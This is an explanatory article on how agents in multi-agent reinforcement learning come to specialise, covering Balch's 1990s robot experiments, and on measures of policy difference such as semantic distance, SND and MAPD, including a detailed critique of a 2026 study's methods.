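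An agent ID is sometimes enough, though. In Navigation, where agents steer to assigned goals, shared networks with IDs did about as well as separate networks in teams of two and four, even when every agent had a different goal. Tessera and colleagues suggest that this is because agents in Navigation are rewarded continuously for getting closer to their goals, whereas rewards in Dispersion are rare. They also examined the embeddings in Navigation, the learned lists of numbers that represent each agent's identity to the hypernetwork. All pairs of embeddings started at a distance of 1.0. After training, the average distance had fallen to 0.88 when four agents had the same goal and could use one policy, but it was almost unchanged, at 1.01, when their goals differed and they needed different policies.

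Many of these experiments did not use a shared reward. The Specialisation Game rewards each agent separately when there are more than two, and Tessera and colleagues ran Dispersion and Navigation with reward sharing switched off. The experiments therefore show more about which networks can learn different policies than about how a shared reward produces them.

### Dividing the work with one policy

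Agents with the same policy and no ID can also divide the work as long as they observe different things, as the two defenders did under the least-travel rule. A simpler rule, "take the landmark that you are closer to than your teammate is", often has the same effect. If the landmarks are at 0 and 1 on a line and the agents are at 0.2 and 0.9, the first agent takes the landmark at 0 and the second takes the one at 1.

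The simpler rule fails if the agents are at 0.4 and 1.8, because the first agent is then nearer than the second to both landmarks. The least-travel rule still assigns the agents to different landmarks.

Here the agents' positions break the symmetry, not their weights. If both agents stood at the same point, neither rule could make them act differently without randomness or an agent ID. A simulation that places agents at random almost never puts them at the same point.

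What each agent can observe matters in the repeated Specialisation Game. All the agents receive the same record of the team's last actions, so a shared network with no agent ID cannot identify which action was the agent's own. If it could, two agents with identical policies could each repeat their last action when the two actions differed and toss a coin otherwise. They would choose the same action half the time on the first step, a quarter of the time on the second, and so on, for an average reward of 0.95 over ten steps.

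Fu and colleagues applied the same principle by having agents choose in turn, each after seeing the earlier choices. The first agent can choose freely, and the others can choose whatever is still needed. In the four-agent permutation game, agents trained this way learned all 24 optimal assignments, while agents with ordinary separate policies learned only one. An agent that chooses in turn may do a different job each time, so the work is divided but no agent has a fixed role.

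Observation probably also explains why the heterogeneity gain in Multi-goal-capture shrank once the agents could observe each other. Amir and colleagues used the reward with U = min and T = max, gave the agents a sensor that detects nearby teammates, and raised its radius from 0 to 0.35. Over four training runs, the gain fell as the radius grew. They report that the agents with a shared network could now sense each other and head for different goals, as we would expect from the nearest-landmark rule. This suggests that the gain shrank because the agents with a shared network did better, rather than because the separate networks got worse.

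This kind of division can give agents lasting roles, depending on where they start each episode. Within an episode, an agent that has reached a landmark will usually remain the nearer one, so it keeps covering that landmark until the end. If the starting positions are random, it may cover the other landmark in the next episode. But if one agent always starts on the left, it will cover the left landmark every time. It then has a lasting role, even though its policy is identical to its teammate's. Agents that consistently cover different landmarks have therefore not necessarily learned different policies.

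### Team rewards in the robot experiments of the 1990s

Researchers had linked shared rewards to specialisation long before these experiments. Balch (1997), in *Learning Roles*, trained teams of four simulated soccer robots against a fixed opponent. Each robot had three ready-made skills: moving to the ball, getting behind the ball and staying in the back of the field. Each learned which skill to use when it was behind the ball and which to use when it wasn't, so there were nine possible policies. All the robots started with the same blank table of values, but each learned its own values.

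Balch trained ten teams with each of two rewards, for 100 games per team. Under the team reward, every robot received +1 when its team scored and −1 when the opponent did. Under the individual reward, only the robot nearest the ball received the +1 or −1.

In all ten teams trained on the team reward, the robots learned different policies. Each team ended up with one forward, one or two goalies, and one or two "mid-backs" that always tried to get behind the ball. These teams beat the opponent by about 6 points to 4 on average. In all ten teams trained on the individual reward, the four robots became identical forwards, and the teams lost by about 4 to 6. Balch argues that a goalie had nothing to gain under the individual reward, since it would often be nearest the ball when the opponent scored but never when its own team did.

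These robots began identical and became specialists in every run with a shared reward. After 100 games, though, the robots with the shared reward still changed policy about 0.25 times per game, compared with 0.05 for those with the individual reward. The remaining changes under the shared reward came from a single robot that switched between goalie and mid-back.

In a later paper, *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch trained teams of up to eight robots to collect red and blue objects and deliver them to bins of the matching colour. The team reward again produced the most diverse teams, but this time they performed worst. More diverse teams tended to make fewer deliveries, the opposite of what he had found in soccer. Balch suggested that soccer requires teamwork, whereas a single robot can forage by itself. Identical foragers in different places will also pick up different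 objects, so they can divide the work without different policies.

Unlike the soccer players, the foraging robots began with random policies, so the teams were most diverse before training. Balch argued that individual rewards made robots more alike by reinforcing the same actions in the same situations. With a team reward, a robot also gets credit for deliveries that others make, so the reward is a much weaker guide to what that robot should do. Some of the diversity in the team-reward groups may therefore have been left over from the random start rather than a result of specialisation.

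Other researchers have since found that letting robots differ can help, including in foraging. *Emergent Specialization in Swarm Systems* studied pairs of agents that had to collaborate without communicating, and found that policies that allowed specialisation generally did as well as or better than policies that forced the agents to be alike. Kaminka and Douchan (2024), in *Heterogeneous Foraging Swarms Can be Better*, argue that foraging swarms can collect more when robots adapt into different roles, even though the swarm's reward is just the sum of what its members collect. So Balch's negative result is better read as a finding about his robots and their training than as a rule about foraging.

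## How is a difference between two policies measured?

To tell whether two agents' policies differ, researchers have to compare what both would do in the same situation. They can compare the outputs of the two networks directly, or first replace each network with something easier to read. Veronese and colleagues replaced each trained network with a short list of logical rules and compared the lists.

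### From recorded actions to rules

The method starts with recordings of what a trained agent observed and which action it took at each time step. Veronese and colleagues translate the numbers in each observation into logical statements, using a small vocabulary they chose in advance. For physical deception, the vocabulary has four predicates: `agent_0`, `agent_1`, `landmark_0` and `landmark_1`. Each takes a direction and a distance. When the rules describe a defender, `agent_0` is the adversary, `agent_1` is the other defender, `landmark_0` is the goal and `landmark_1` is the decoy. Distances are coordinates multiplied by ten, with the decimals dropped, so `landmark_0(west, 5)` means that the goal is half a unit to the west.

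The statements that hold at one moment form a context. Translating observations into contexts loses some information, because two observations that produce the same statements become the same context, even if the network responds to them differently. The vocabulary also labels the landmarks as goal and decoy, so no rule can describe a defender that always heads for whichever landmark comes first in its observation.

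ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, then searches for rules that reproduce the agent's actions. *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) explains that an example can consist of a context, a list of things that must follow from the rules in that context, and a list of things that must not. If a defender moved left, "move left" goes on the first list and the other three moves go on the second.

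ILASP searches for the shortest set of rules that gets the examples right, using only rules that the vocabulary allows. It measures length by counting literals, the individual statements that make up the rules. Users can also give each example a penalty. ILASP then minimises the length of the rules plus the penalties for the examples they get wrong, so it may leave out an example if covering it would take too many extra literals.

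Often, no set of these rules can fit every example. If a defender moves left on one visit to a context and up on another, the rules can't satisfy both examples, because one requires left without up and the other requires up without left. Veronese and colleagues define the learning task as covering every example, but they report activation rates well below 1, so their rules evidently failed to reproduce many of the recorded actions.

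One of the rules they learned for a defender is:

```
move_left :- V1 <= 15; landmark_0(west, V1).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", the semicolon means "and", and `V1` stands for a distance. In plain words, the rule is "move left if the goal is to the west and no more than 1.5 units away". Another rule for the same defender is:

```
move_down :- V1 <= 10; agent_0(south, V1).
```

This rule means "move down if the adversary is to the south and no more than 1 unit away". Veronese and colleagues interpret this as the defender trying to direct the adversary away, but the rule itself contains only a condition and an action.

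### What an answer set is

For rules this simple, an answer set is everything that follows from the rules and the facts of a context. Only the actions in it matter for comparing behaviour. Suppose the goal is half a unit to the west and the adversary is half a unit to the south. Both rules above apply, so they prescribe {left, down}. If the goal is to the east and the adversary is to the north, neither rule applies and the set of prescribed actions is empty. The rules can therefore prescribe two actions or none, although the defender takes exactly one action at every step.

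More complicated programs can have several answer sets. Law and colleagues give the example of a program in which a coin lands on heads if it does not land on tails, and on tails if it does not land on heads. With one coin, this program has two answer sets, one for each side. The conditions in Veronese and colleagues' rules describe only the agent's surroundings, not other actions, so each context has exactly one answer set.

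### How well do the rules fit?

The activation rate measures how often the rules prescribe what the agent actually did. For an action *a*, it is

α(*a*) = (times the agent took *a* and its rules prescribed *a*) / (times the agent took *a*).

If a defender moved left 50 times and its rules prescribe left in 40 of those cases, the activation rate for left is 0.8. Veronese and colleagues write that adding up the rates for all actions gives a rate for the whole set of rules. This sum can exceed 1, since four rates of 0.8 add up to 3.2. The share of all recorded actions that the rules prescribe is easier to interpret.

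Prescribing extra actions does not lower the activation rate. A set of rules that prescribed all four moves in every context would score 1 for every action but show nothing about what the agent does. ILASP's learning process discourages such rules, because each extra action violates an example's list of things that must not follow. Still, a high activation rate alone does not show that the rules single out the right action.

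### Comparing the text of the rules

Syntactic distance measures how far two sets of rules differ in the rules they contain. For each action, Veronese and colleagues collect the full conditions under which each set prescribes it. If B₁(*a*) and B₂(*a*) are the two collections of conditions for action *a*, the distance is

λ(*a*) = 1 − |B₁(*a*) ∩ B₂(*a*)| / |B₁(*a*) ∪ B₂(*a*)|.

The numerator counts the conditions that appear in both collections, and the denominator counts the distinct conditions in either. If both sets prescribe left when the goal is near in the west, and one also prescribes left when the adversary is near in the east, they share one condition out of two, so the distance for left is 1/2. Averaging λ(*a*) over all actions gives the syntactic distance between the two sets.

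This measure is very sensitive to small differences between rules. Suppose one defender's only rule for moving left applies when the goal is at most 15 to the west, and the other's applies when it is at most 14 to the west. Because the conditions differ, the syntactic distance for that action is 1, the highest possible value, although the two rules disagree only when the goal is exactly 15 to the west. A high syntactic distance therefore does not show that two agents rely on different features of their surroundings, let alone that they behave differently.

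### Comparing the prescribed actions

Semantic distance avoids this problem by comparing the actions that the rules prescribe in the same context. If A₁(*c*) and A₂(*c*) are the sets of actions prescribed in context *c*, then

δ(*c*) = 1 − |A₁(*c*) ∩ A₂(*c*)| / |A₁(*c*) ∪ A₂(*c*)|.

This is the same calculation, one minus shared items over all items, which statisticians call the Jaccard distance. Veronese and colleagues average it over a list of contexts. The following invented example has four:

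| Context | First agent's rules | Second agent's rules | Shared actions | All actions | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {left} | {left} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | {left} | {up} | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | {left, up} | {left} | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | nothing | nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined |

In the last context, the formula divides zero by zero, so the distance there is undefined. The three defined distances add up to 1.5. Counting the undefined case as 0 gives an average of 1.5/4 = 0.375, dropping it gives 1.5/3 = 0.5, and counting it as 1 gives 2.5/4 = 0.625. The same two sets of rules can therefore look fairly similar or fairly different depending on this choice, which has nothing to do with the agents.

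Veronese and colleagues do not state which convention they used for empty sets, and there is no standard one. The Python library SciPy gives a distance of 0 when both sets are empty. The R package mlr3measures treats the index as undefined if two or more sets are empty, according to its documentation, *Jaccard Similarity Index*.

Dropping these contexts and reporting their number seems most informative. The agents acted in context 4, but the rules failed to capture what they did, so the context is not evidence that the agents agree or that they disagree.

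The choice matters even more when researchers compute the distance for one action at a time, as Veronese and colleagues also do. They keep only the rules for that action, so each set of rules prescribes either the action or nothing. The distance is 0 if both sets prescribe it, 1 if only one does, and undefined if neither does. Even when two agents' rules both prescribe moving left in a given context, the distances for the other three moves are undefined there.

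In the example, the averages for single actions are:

| Action | Undefined counts as 0 | Undefined dropped | Undefined counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Up | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right | 0.00 | no value | 1.00 |
| Down | 0.00 | no value | 1.00 |

Neither set of rules ever prescribes right or down, yet the distance for those actions can be anything from the minimum to the maximum.

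The formula also leaves open whether to count the facts of the context, which are strictly part of an answer set along with the actions. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an ILASP example with the answer sets {p, r} and {q, r}, where r is a fact from the context. The distance between them is 2/3 if r is counted and 1 if it is left out.

If each context in the four-context example had four such facts, counting them would make the distances 0, 1/3, 1/6 and 0, and their average only 0.125. Every distance would be defined, because the sets would never be empty. Veronese and colleagues describe semantic distance as a measure of divergence in behaviour, and that description makes sense only if they leave out the shared facts.

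### What "semantic" means here

Semantic distance compares the actions that follow from two sets of rules. "Semantic" is used here in its logical sense, in which a program's syntax is its text and its semantics is what follows from that text. The calculation uses nothing from inside either network, so it doesn't compare what the networks know or what concepts they have.

The concepts in the rules come from the researchers' vocabulary. A rule that mentions the goal in the west shows only that this description helped to predict the agent's actions, not that the network has a hidden unit for "goal in the west". Two networks have a semantic distance of 0 if their rules prescribe the same actions in every context, even if their internal representations are entirely different.

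Semantic distance also compares the rules rather than the policies themselves. If the rules fit one defender badly, their errors affect the distance along with any real difference between the defenders. Researchers with access to the trained networks can avoid this source of error by giving both networks the same observation and comparing the outputs.

### System Neural Diversity

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, developed a measure of this kind. They feed an observation *o* to the policies of two agents, *i* and *j*, and compute the distance between the resulting probability distributions over actions. They then average over a set O of observations:

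d(*i*, *j*) = (1/|O|) Σ W₂(π_i(*o*), π_j(*o*)), summed over all *o* in O.

W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which is based on the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other by moving probability from place to place. System Neural Diversity, or SND, is the average of d(*i*, *j*) over all pairs in a team of *n* agents:

SND = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ d(*i*, *j*), summed over all pairs with *i* < *j*.

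For two defenders there is only one pair, so SND is simply the distance between them.

W₂ suits agents with continuous actions, such as a robot that chooses its velocity. Their policies often output a bell curve, described by a mean and a standard deviation. For two bell curves, W₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared difference in means and the squared difference in standard deviations. If one agent's velocity has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, and the other's has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, W₂ is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

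Bettini and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance over the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence because trained policies tend to become nearly deterministic. Suppose two agents' mean actions differ by 0.3. If both standard deviations are 0.1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 4.5, and if both shrink to 0.01, it rises to 450. The Wasserstein distance is 0.3 in both cases. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, so if two agents are each close to a third, they cannot be far from each other.

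Bettini and colleagues run the team, record what every agent observes, and give each recorded observation to both policies. In their later work on soccer, they say this shows how an agent's action differs from what its teammates would do in its place. The method requires all agents to have the same kinds of observations and actions.

Using recorded observations avoids testing networks on situations that never occur in the task, where their behaviour might be arbitrary. But some recorded observations may still be unfamiliar to one of the networks. Suppose two defenders have separate networks, and one always guards the goal while the other always guards the decoy. The goal defender's network was trained on few observations from beside the decoy, but the calculation includes them anyway. Part of the measured distance may therefore come from the network's response to unfamiliar observations rather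 than from anything the defenders do in play. Semantic distance has the same weakness when researchers apply one agent's rules to contexts that only its teammate met.

Bettini and colleagues tested SND on a navigation task in which each agent has an assigned goal. Every agent observes the positions of all the goals, so agents with different goals need different policies. With four agents, SND fell as more of them shared a goal and approached zero when all four had the same goal. The test shows that SND detects differences that researchers built into the task, here through individual rewards.

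A team's result also depends on how many agents do the same thing. When half the agents had one goal and half had another, SND was 1.49 with two agents, 0.98 with four, 0.85 with six and 0.81 with eight. The formula predicts this fall because larger teams contain more pairs with the same goal, which lower the average. When every agent had its own goal, SND hardly changed, from 1.51 with two agents to 1.43 with eight. Balch's earlier measure, hierarchic social entropy, rose from 1.51 to 5.21 over the same range. SND therefore measures how different a typical pair is rather than how many kinds of behaviour the team has.

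Because SND averages over observations, it can also be low when policies have a brief but essential difference. A distance of 1 in a tenth of all observations gives the same average as a distance of 0.1 in every observation. Bettini and colleagues used a shared reward to train two robots of different sizes, joined by a rigid bar, to pass through a wall with one large gap and one small gap. Teams with one common policy never got through, because the robots could not observe their own sizes. Teams with separate policies got through, but their SND fell during training. Bettini and colleagues explain that the robots had to differ only while lining up with the gaps and could behave alike for the rest of the route.

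### Multi-Agent Policy Distance

The Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability must move between actions, so it needs a distance between each pair of actions. For velocities, the numerical difference is a natural choice, but discrete actions such as "left" and "up" have no natural spacing. *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with five numbered actions. Agent A always takes action 1, B always takes action 4 and C always takes action 5. If distance is the difference between action numbers, A and B are 3 apart while B and C are only 1 apart. Renumbering the actions would change these distances without changing any agent's behaviour.

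When all agents have the same discrete actions, as the defenders do, a simple remedy is to set the distance between any two different actions to 1. The ordinary Wasserstein distance then becomes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the agents' action probabilities. It is 1 for both A and B and B and C. If one defender goes left with probability 0.7 and up with probability 0.3, and the other has these probabilities reversed, the distance is 0.4. Bettini and colleagues note that McKee and colleagues used the total variation distance in 2022, estimating the probabilities from sampled actions.

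Hu and colleagues wanted a method that would also work for agents with different kinds of actions or observations. Their Multi-Agent Policy Distance, or MAPD, compares learned representations of the agents' decisions. It uses an auto-encoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses its input into a short code and the other reconstructs the input from that code. The method works as follows:

1. An agent receives an observation and its policy produces probabilities for its actions.
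2. The encoder takes in the observation and those probabilities and produces a distribution over codes, p(*z* | *o*).
3. The decoder takes in a code drawn from that distribution, along with the observation, and tries to reconstruct the action probabilities.
4. Training adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction accurate, while keeping the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution.

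The distance between agents *i* and *j* adds up the differences between their codes over the relevant observations:

d(*i*, *j*) = ∫ W(p_i(*z* | *o*), p_j(*z* | *o*)) d*o*,

where W is a distance between distributions. Like Bettini and colleagues, Hu and colleagues estimate this from observations that occur when the agents perform the task. If two agents receive different kinds of observations, padding puts them into a common format.

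Hu and colleagues tested 15 agents with separate networks, five in each of three colours, that had to move to landmarks of their own colour. They report policy distances for two agents of each colour. The distances were below 1.1 between agents of the same colour and above 2.1 between agents of different colours. The gap remained when they shuffled the order of the numbers in the agents' observations. The results are averages over four training runs, and the auto-encoder needed only 100 steps of recorded data.

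The scale of the codes depends on how the auto-encoder learned to arrange them, so a distance of 2 may not mean the same thing in two different auto-encoders. If the encoder fails to distinguish two different sets of probabilities, MAPD will miss that difference. Hu and colleagues write that the "semantics" of each dimension of the code do not concern them, so the measure can show that two decisions differ but not how they differ.

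A second version of MAPD partly addresses this. Its decoder predicts a quantity the researchers choose, such as an agent's distance to a landmark at the next step, instead of reconstructing the action probabilities. When Hu and colleagues chose the distance to one particular landmark, the policy distance between agents of different colours was about three times that between agents of the same colour. When they chose each agent's distance to the landmark of its own colour, all the policy distances were below 0.01. The agents headed for different places but approached their own landmarks in almost the same way. Whether two policies count as different therefore depends partly on which aspect of behaviour the researchers measure.

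Hu and colleagues also claim that if the distance between two agents is zero, they have the same network weights. That is wrong in general, as the earlier example of shuffled hidden units shows.

The measures differ mainly in what they compare and in what they leave out:

| Measure | What it compares | What it needs | What it ignores | Situations used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation rate | An agent's rules with its recorded actions | Recordings and a vocabulary | Extra actions that the rules prescribe | Recorded time steps |
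| Syntactic distance | Conditions in two sets of rules | Two sets of rules in one vocabulary | Whether different conditions lead to the same actions | None |
| Semantic distance | Actions prescribed by two sets of rules | Two sets of rules, shared contexts and a convention for empty sets | Action probabilities and behaviour that the rules miss | A chosen list of contexts |
| SND | Action distributions from the networks | Network outputs and matching observations and actions | Where in the task the difference occurs | Observations recorded from the whole team |
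| MAPD | Learned codes for the agents' decisions | Network outputs and a trained auto-encoder | Differences that the codes do not capture | Recorded observations, padded if necessary |

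## What did the July 2026 study find, and could its measure have produced the result?

Veronese and colleagues measured semantic distance between agents in two tasks. In a simulated warehouse, two robots with a shared reward became more alike during training. In physical deception, two defenders with a shared reward stayed almost as far apart as a defender and the adversary. The researchers think the defenders divided the work, but the method used to extract and compare the rules could also have produced the large distance.

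### How they trained and compared the agents

In the warehouse task, RWARE, each simulated robot has to drive under a requested shelf, pick it up, carry it to a goal cell and then return it to an empty place. According to the developers' documentation, *Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)*, robots without a load can pass beneath shelves, but loaded robots have to keep to the corridors. Each delivery earns a reward of 1, and the simulation then requests another shelf at random. Nothing else earns a reward, so robots that start by acting at random rarely get any feedback.

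Veronese and colleagues used an 11-by-10 grid with 32 shelves, two of which were requested at any time. Episodes lasted 100 steps. Each of the two robots observed the 7-by-7 block of cells around it and could turn left, turn right, move forward, or use a load action that picked up or put down a shelf.

The researchers trained the agents in both tasks with MAPPO, using the EPyMARL software library. They used 10 random seeds in the warehouse and five in physical deception. At checkpoints during training, they learned a set of rules from each agent's recorded actions and computed the distances between the sets. In the warehouse, the rules could refer to what the robot was carrying and to the direction and distance of requested shelves, goal cells and the other robot.

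Some of the rules make sense. For example, under one rule, the robot loads when it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is zero cells away. In the simulation, a robot can pick up a shelf only from beneath it.

### The contrast between the tasks

The semantic distance between the warehouse robots fell during training for every action except turning right. Veronese and colleagues attribute the exception to that action's low activation rate. The syntactic distance hardly fell, so the robots' rules still differed as text although they increasingly prescribed the same actions.

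In physical deception, the distance between defenders and the adversary was very high, as the researchers expected for agents with opposing rewards. The distance between the two defenders was nearly as high. The researchers write that this is "most likely" because the defenders develop complementary strategies, such as covering different landmarks.

Veronese and colleagues did not test that explanation. They print example rules for one defender but not its partner, and they don't report which landmark each defender covered. They do infer from the adversary's behaviour that the defenders covered both landmarks. Late in training, the adversary's activation rates for moving up and down dropped to zero. They explain that the landmarks were often nearly level with each other, so the adversary mostly moved sideways between them without success.

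This inference is weak. The simulation places the landmarks at random in a square, so they are as likely to line up vertically as horizontally. Making few vertical moves also doesn't explain a rate of zero, because the activation rate is a share of the moves the agent did make. Even if the inference is right, it shows only that the pair covered both landmarks, not that each defender had its own landmark.

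The results appear as curves with shaded 95% confidence intervals, so there is no number for how close "nearly" is. Each training run supplies only one pair of defenders, so the defenders' curve averages five distances, while the warehouse curve averages ten. If distances vary equally between runs in both tasks, the standard formula gives an interval about 1.7 times as wide for five runs as for ten.

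### Rules that miss most of the actions

In the warehouse, the activation rate of the complete rule sets rose from about 8% to a peak of almost 30%. If this is the share of all recorded actions, the rules failed to prescribe about 70% of the robots' actions even at the peak. If it is instead the sum of the rates for the four actions, the fit was worse, because the average rate per action was below 8% even at the peak.

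Rules can miss this many actions if ILASP is allowed to leave examples unexplained. *Online inductive learning from answer sets for efficient reinforcement learning exploration* (Veronese, Meli and Farinelli, 2025) allowed this by treating the examples as noisy, and the July study probably did the same. The vocabulary may also contribute, since it has no term for the direction a robot is facing. If "north" means north on the map rather than straight ahead, the rules lack the information needed to determine where a robot will go when it moves forward.

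When rules capture so few actions, two sets of rules can differ by chance. ILASP searches for short rules, and several may fit a record about equally well, so a small difference between two records could change which one it selects. Some of the published rules look like accidents of this kind. Under one, the adversary moves right when a certain landmark is to the north, and under another, it moves right when that landmark is close by to the south, though neither position is an obvious reason to move right.

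Researchers could measure this effect by splitting one defender's record in half, learning rules from each half and computing the distance between the two sets. Both halves come from the same network, so any distance comes from the method. The researchers should then compare half of one defender's record with half of its partner's, so that every rule set is learned from the same amount of data. If the two defenders are 0.65 apart and two halves of one record are 0.60 apart, there is little evidence that the defenders differ. If the halves are only 0.20 apart, most of the difference between the defenders is real. The split should keep whole episodes together, because neighbouring time steps are nearly identical and dividing them between the halves would make the halves look too similar.

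This problem is probably less serious for the defenders than for the robots. Veronese and colleagues report much higher activation rates for movement in physical deception than in the warehouse, and the defenders' rates rose by similar amounts for all four moves.

Another of their tests is less reassuring. They randomly changed the values in one predicate at a time, for example by replacing one direction with another, and recomputed the activation rate. In the warehouse, the rate fell sharply when they scrambled what the robot was carrying or where the requested shelves were. Scrambling had a smaller effect in physical deception, and they conclude that all the features there are equally important. But the rules may have matched the agents' moves almost as well when given false information about the surroundings, in which case they capture little of the policies. Scrambling all the predicates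 at once would help decide between these explanations, because the activation rate should fall sharply if the features matter.

### Contexts in which neither set prescribes an action

Rules that miss many actions will often prescribe nothing, so the unstated convention for handling empty sets could produce a trend even if the policies were not becoming more alike.

Suppose each robot's rules prescribe loading in a share *f* of contexts, and the two robots' rules are unrelated. Both sets then prescribe loading in *f*² of the contexts, exactly one does in 2*f*(1 − *f*), and neither does in (1 − *f*)². If *f* rises from 0.08 to 0.30, the average distance changes as follows:

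| Convention when neither set prescribes loading | Distance at *f* = 0.08 | Distance at *f* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as 0 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Drop | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Count as 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The distance falls under two of the conventions, although the rules remain unrelated, and rises under the other. The values of *f* are only illustrative, because the activation rate is not the share of contexts in which rules prescribe an action.

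This effect could explain part of the fall for loading, whose activation rate grew considerably. It is less likely to explain the falls for moving forward and turning left, since movement rates stayed almost constant. Veronese and colleagues could settle this by stating their convention and reporting how often both sets, one set or neither prescribes each action.

### Situations that agents rarely meet

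Veronese and colleagues average the distance over a set of contexts, but they don't say whose records the contexts came from. Taken literally, their formula counts each different context once, however often it occurred. Suppose two defenders' rules agree in 10 contexts that make up 900 of 1,000 recorded time steps, and disagree in 90 contexts that make up the other 100. The average distance is 0.9 if each context counts once, but 0.1 if each time step does.

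An agent may also never meet some contexts, so its rules for them are extrapolations. Researchers could weight each context by how often the two agents visited it, and separately compute the distance over only the contexts both visited. If the defenders' distance remained high in those shared contexts, unfamiliar contexts could not explain it.

### Different moves with the same effect

Two agents can also choose different actions and get the same result. Veronese and colleagues point out that a warehouse robot can turn right by turning left three times. That takes longer, but a robot that needs to turn around can make two left turns or two right turns in the same time. If one robot always turned around to the left and the other to the right, their semantic distance would be 1 at the start of each turn, although both would end up facing the same way. This may be another reason the distance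 for turning right did not fall. In physical deception, an agent can choose between equally fast routes on every diagonal journey.

To allow for this, researchers could count two actions as the same if swapping one for the other barely changes the return. They would need more than a record of the actions taken. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, by Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, describes a method that uses extra information generated during training to turn a policy into rules. For the defenders, researchers could restart the simulation from a recorded state, force each move in turn, let the trained policies continue and compare the returns.

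However, that control could remove too much. A defender's first step towards the goal and its first step towards the decoy might lead to the same return if its partner then covered the other landmark. Counting those steps as the same would hide the difference that Veronese and colleagues have in mind. It would be better to compare where a defender ends up after each first move, since a change of route usually leads to the same landmark and a change of job does not.

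Veronese and colleagues may have left out time steps in which an agent did nothing. They do not explain how they treated these steps, and their list of actions for physical deception does not include doing nothing. For the warehouse they list four actions, while the code examples in *Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)* give each robot five. A defender that has reached its landmark has little reason to move, so if they left these steps out, their measure describes how defenders travel to a landmark better than it describes how they guard it. Adding a predicate for doing nothing would fix this.

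### The adversary as a yardstick

The claim that the defenders differ nearly as much as opponents do depends on a valid comparison with the adversary, but the same name can refer to different things in the two sets of rules. In rules describing a defender, `agent_0` is the adversary and `landmark_0` is the goal. In rules describing the adversary, `agent_0` is a defender, and `landmark_0` cannot stand for the goal if the vocabulary contains only what the adversary observes.

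The same logical context therefore describes different situations for the two agents, so the measured distance between them could be too low or too high. If both had the rule "move left if `agent_0` is to the west", the distance would be 0, even though the defender would be approaching the adversary and the adversary would be approaching a defender. Two agents that both headed for the goal could have a high distance because their rules described the goal in different terms.

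The adversary's rules for moving up and down had an activation rate of zero, which means they reproduced none of its actual moves in those directions. So for two of the four actions, the comparison is between a defender's rules and rules that do not describe the adversary.

The two defenders' predicates do have matching meanings, so none of this affects the distance between them. Better comparisons would be pairs of defenders whose difference is known in advance. Researchers could measure one pair running exact copies of the same network and another trained to cover different landmarks, then see which pair the ordinary defenders resemble more.

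### Did the agents share a network?

EPyMARL can train one network for all agents or a separate network for each, according to its documentation, *Extended Python MARL framework*. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the library, tested both options, and noted that the choice can affect agents' final returns. Veronese and colleagues do not report which option they used.

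If the warehouse robots in the July study shared a network, that may be why they became alike. In *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023) also used EPyMARL to train agents with MAPPO in RWARE. Their agents shared a network and used the available actions in similar proportions. The researchers attribute this similarity to the sharing, which is plausible but untested, because they trained no separate networks for comparison.

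If the defenders shared a network without an agent ID, they had the same policy, and all of the semantic distance between them came from the recordings and the extracted rules. There would then be no difference in policy to explain. Veronese and colleagues have made their experiments public, so the configuration files should show whether the defenders shared a network in this way. Comparing the defenders' action probabilities for the same observations should also show whether their policies differed.

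### Did the adversary have its own reward?

The reward setting also needs checking. By default, EPyMARL gives every agent the sum of all the agents' rewards, as Agents Lab's *EPyMARL 2.0* explains. This is harmless in the warehouse, where it makes the reward fully shared, but it would change the game in physical deception.

Let D be the adversary's distance to the goal and *d* the nearer defender's distance. Each defender's reward is D − *d*, and the adversary's is −D. The total is

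2(D − *d*) − D = D − 2*d*.

If all three agents received this total, the adversary would do better the further it stayed from the goal. The defenders would no longer need to deceive it, and comparing them with the adversary would mean comparing agents with the same objective.

Veronese and colleagues describe different rewards for the defenders and the adversary, which suggests that they changed the default. Agents Lab confirms that MAPPO can train on individual rewards in the library's current version. EPyMARL also comes with a pretrained adversary. If they used it, only the two defenders needed training, and adding up their rewards would do no harm. Veronese and colleagues do not report these settings.

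One of the example rules would fit the altered game. Under this rule, the adversary moves up when both landmarks and a defender are below it, which takes it away from both possible goals. But the adversary's rules matched none of its upward moves late in training, so this rule is very weak evidence of what the adversary had learned.

### Changes after the reward levelled off

Veronese and colleagues also found that the distances kept changing after the return had levelled off. They take this as a sign that the policies were still changing and being refined. Policies can change while the return stays steady, since a team can do equally well in several ways, but a steady return is not evidence that the changes were improvements.

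One alternative explanation is policy churn. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied value-based learning, in which a network estimates the value of each action and the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate. They found that a handful of training updates could change the preferred action in a large fraction of states. This happened in a typical set-up, the DQN algorithm playing Atari video games, but was not limited to specific algorithms or environments. They concluded that the most likely cause is that deep networks learn from high-variance updates, which depend heavily on the experience the algorithm happens to use. If something similar happened to the defenders, their policies and the distance between them could keep changing even if the defenders did not improve.

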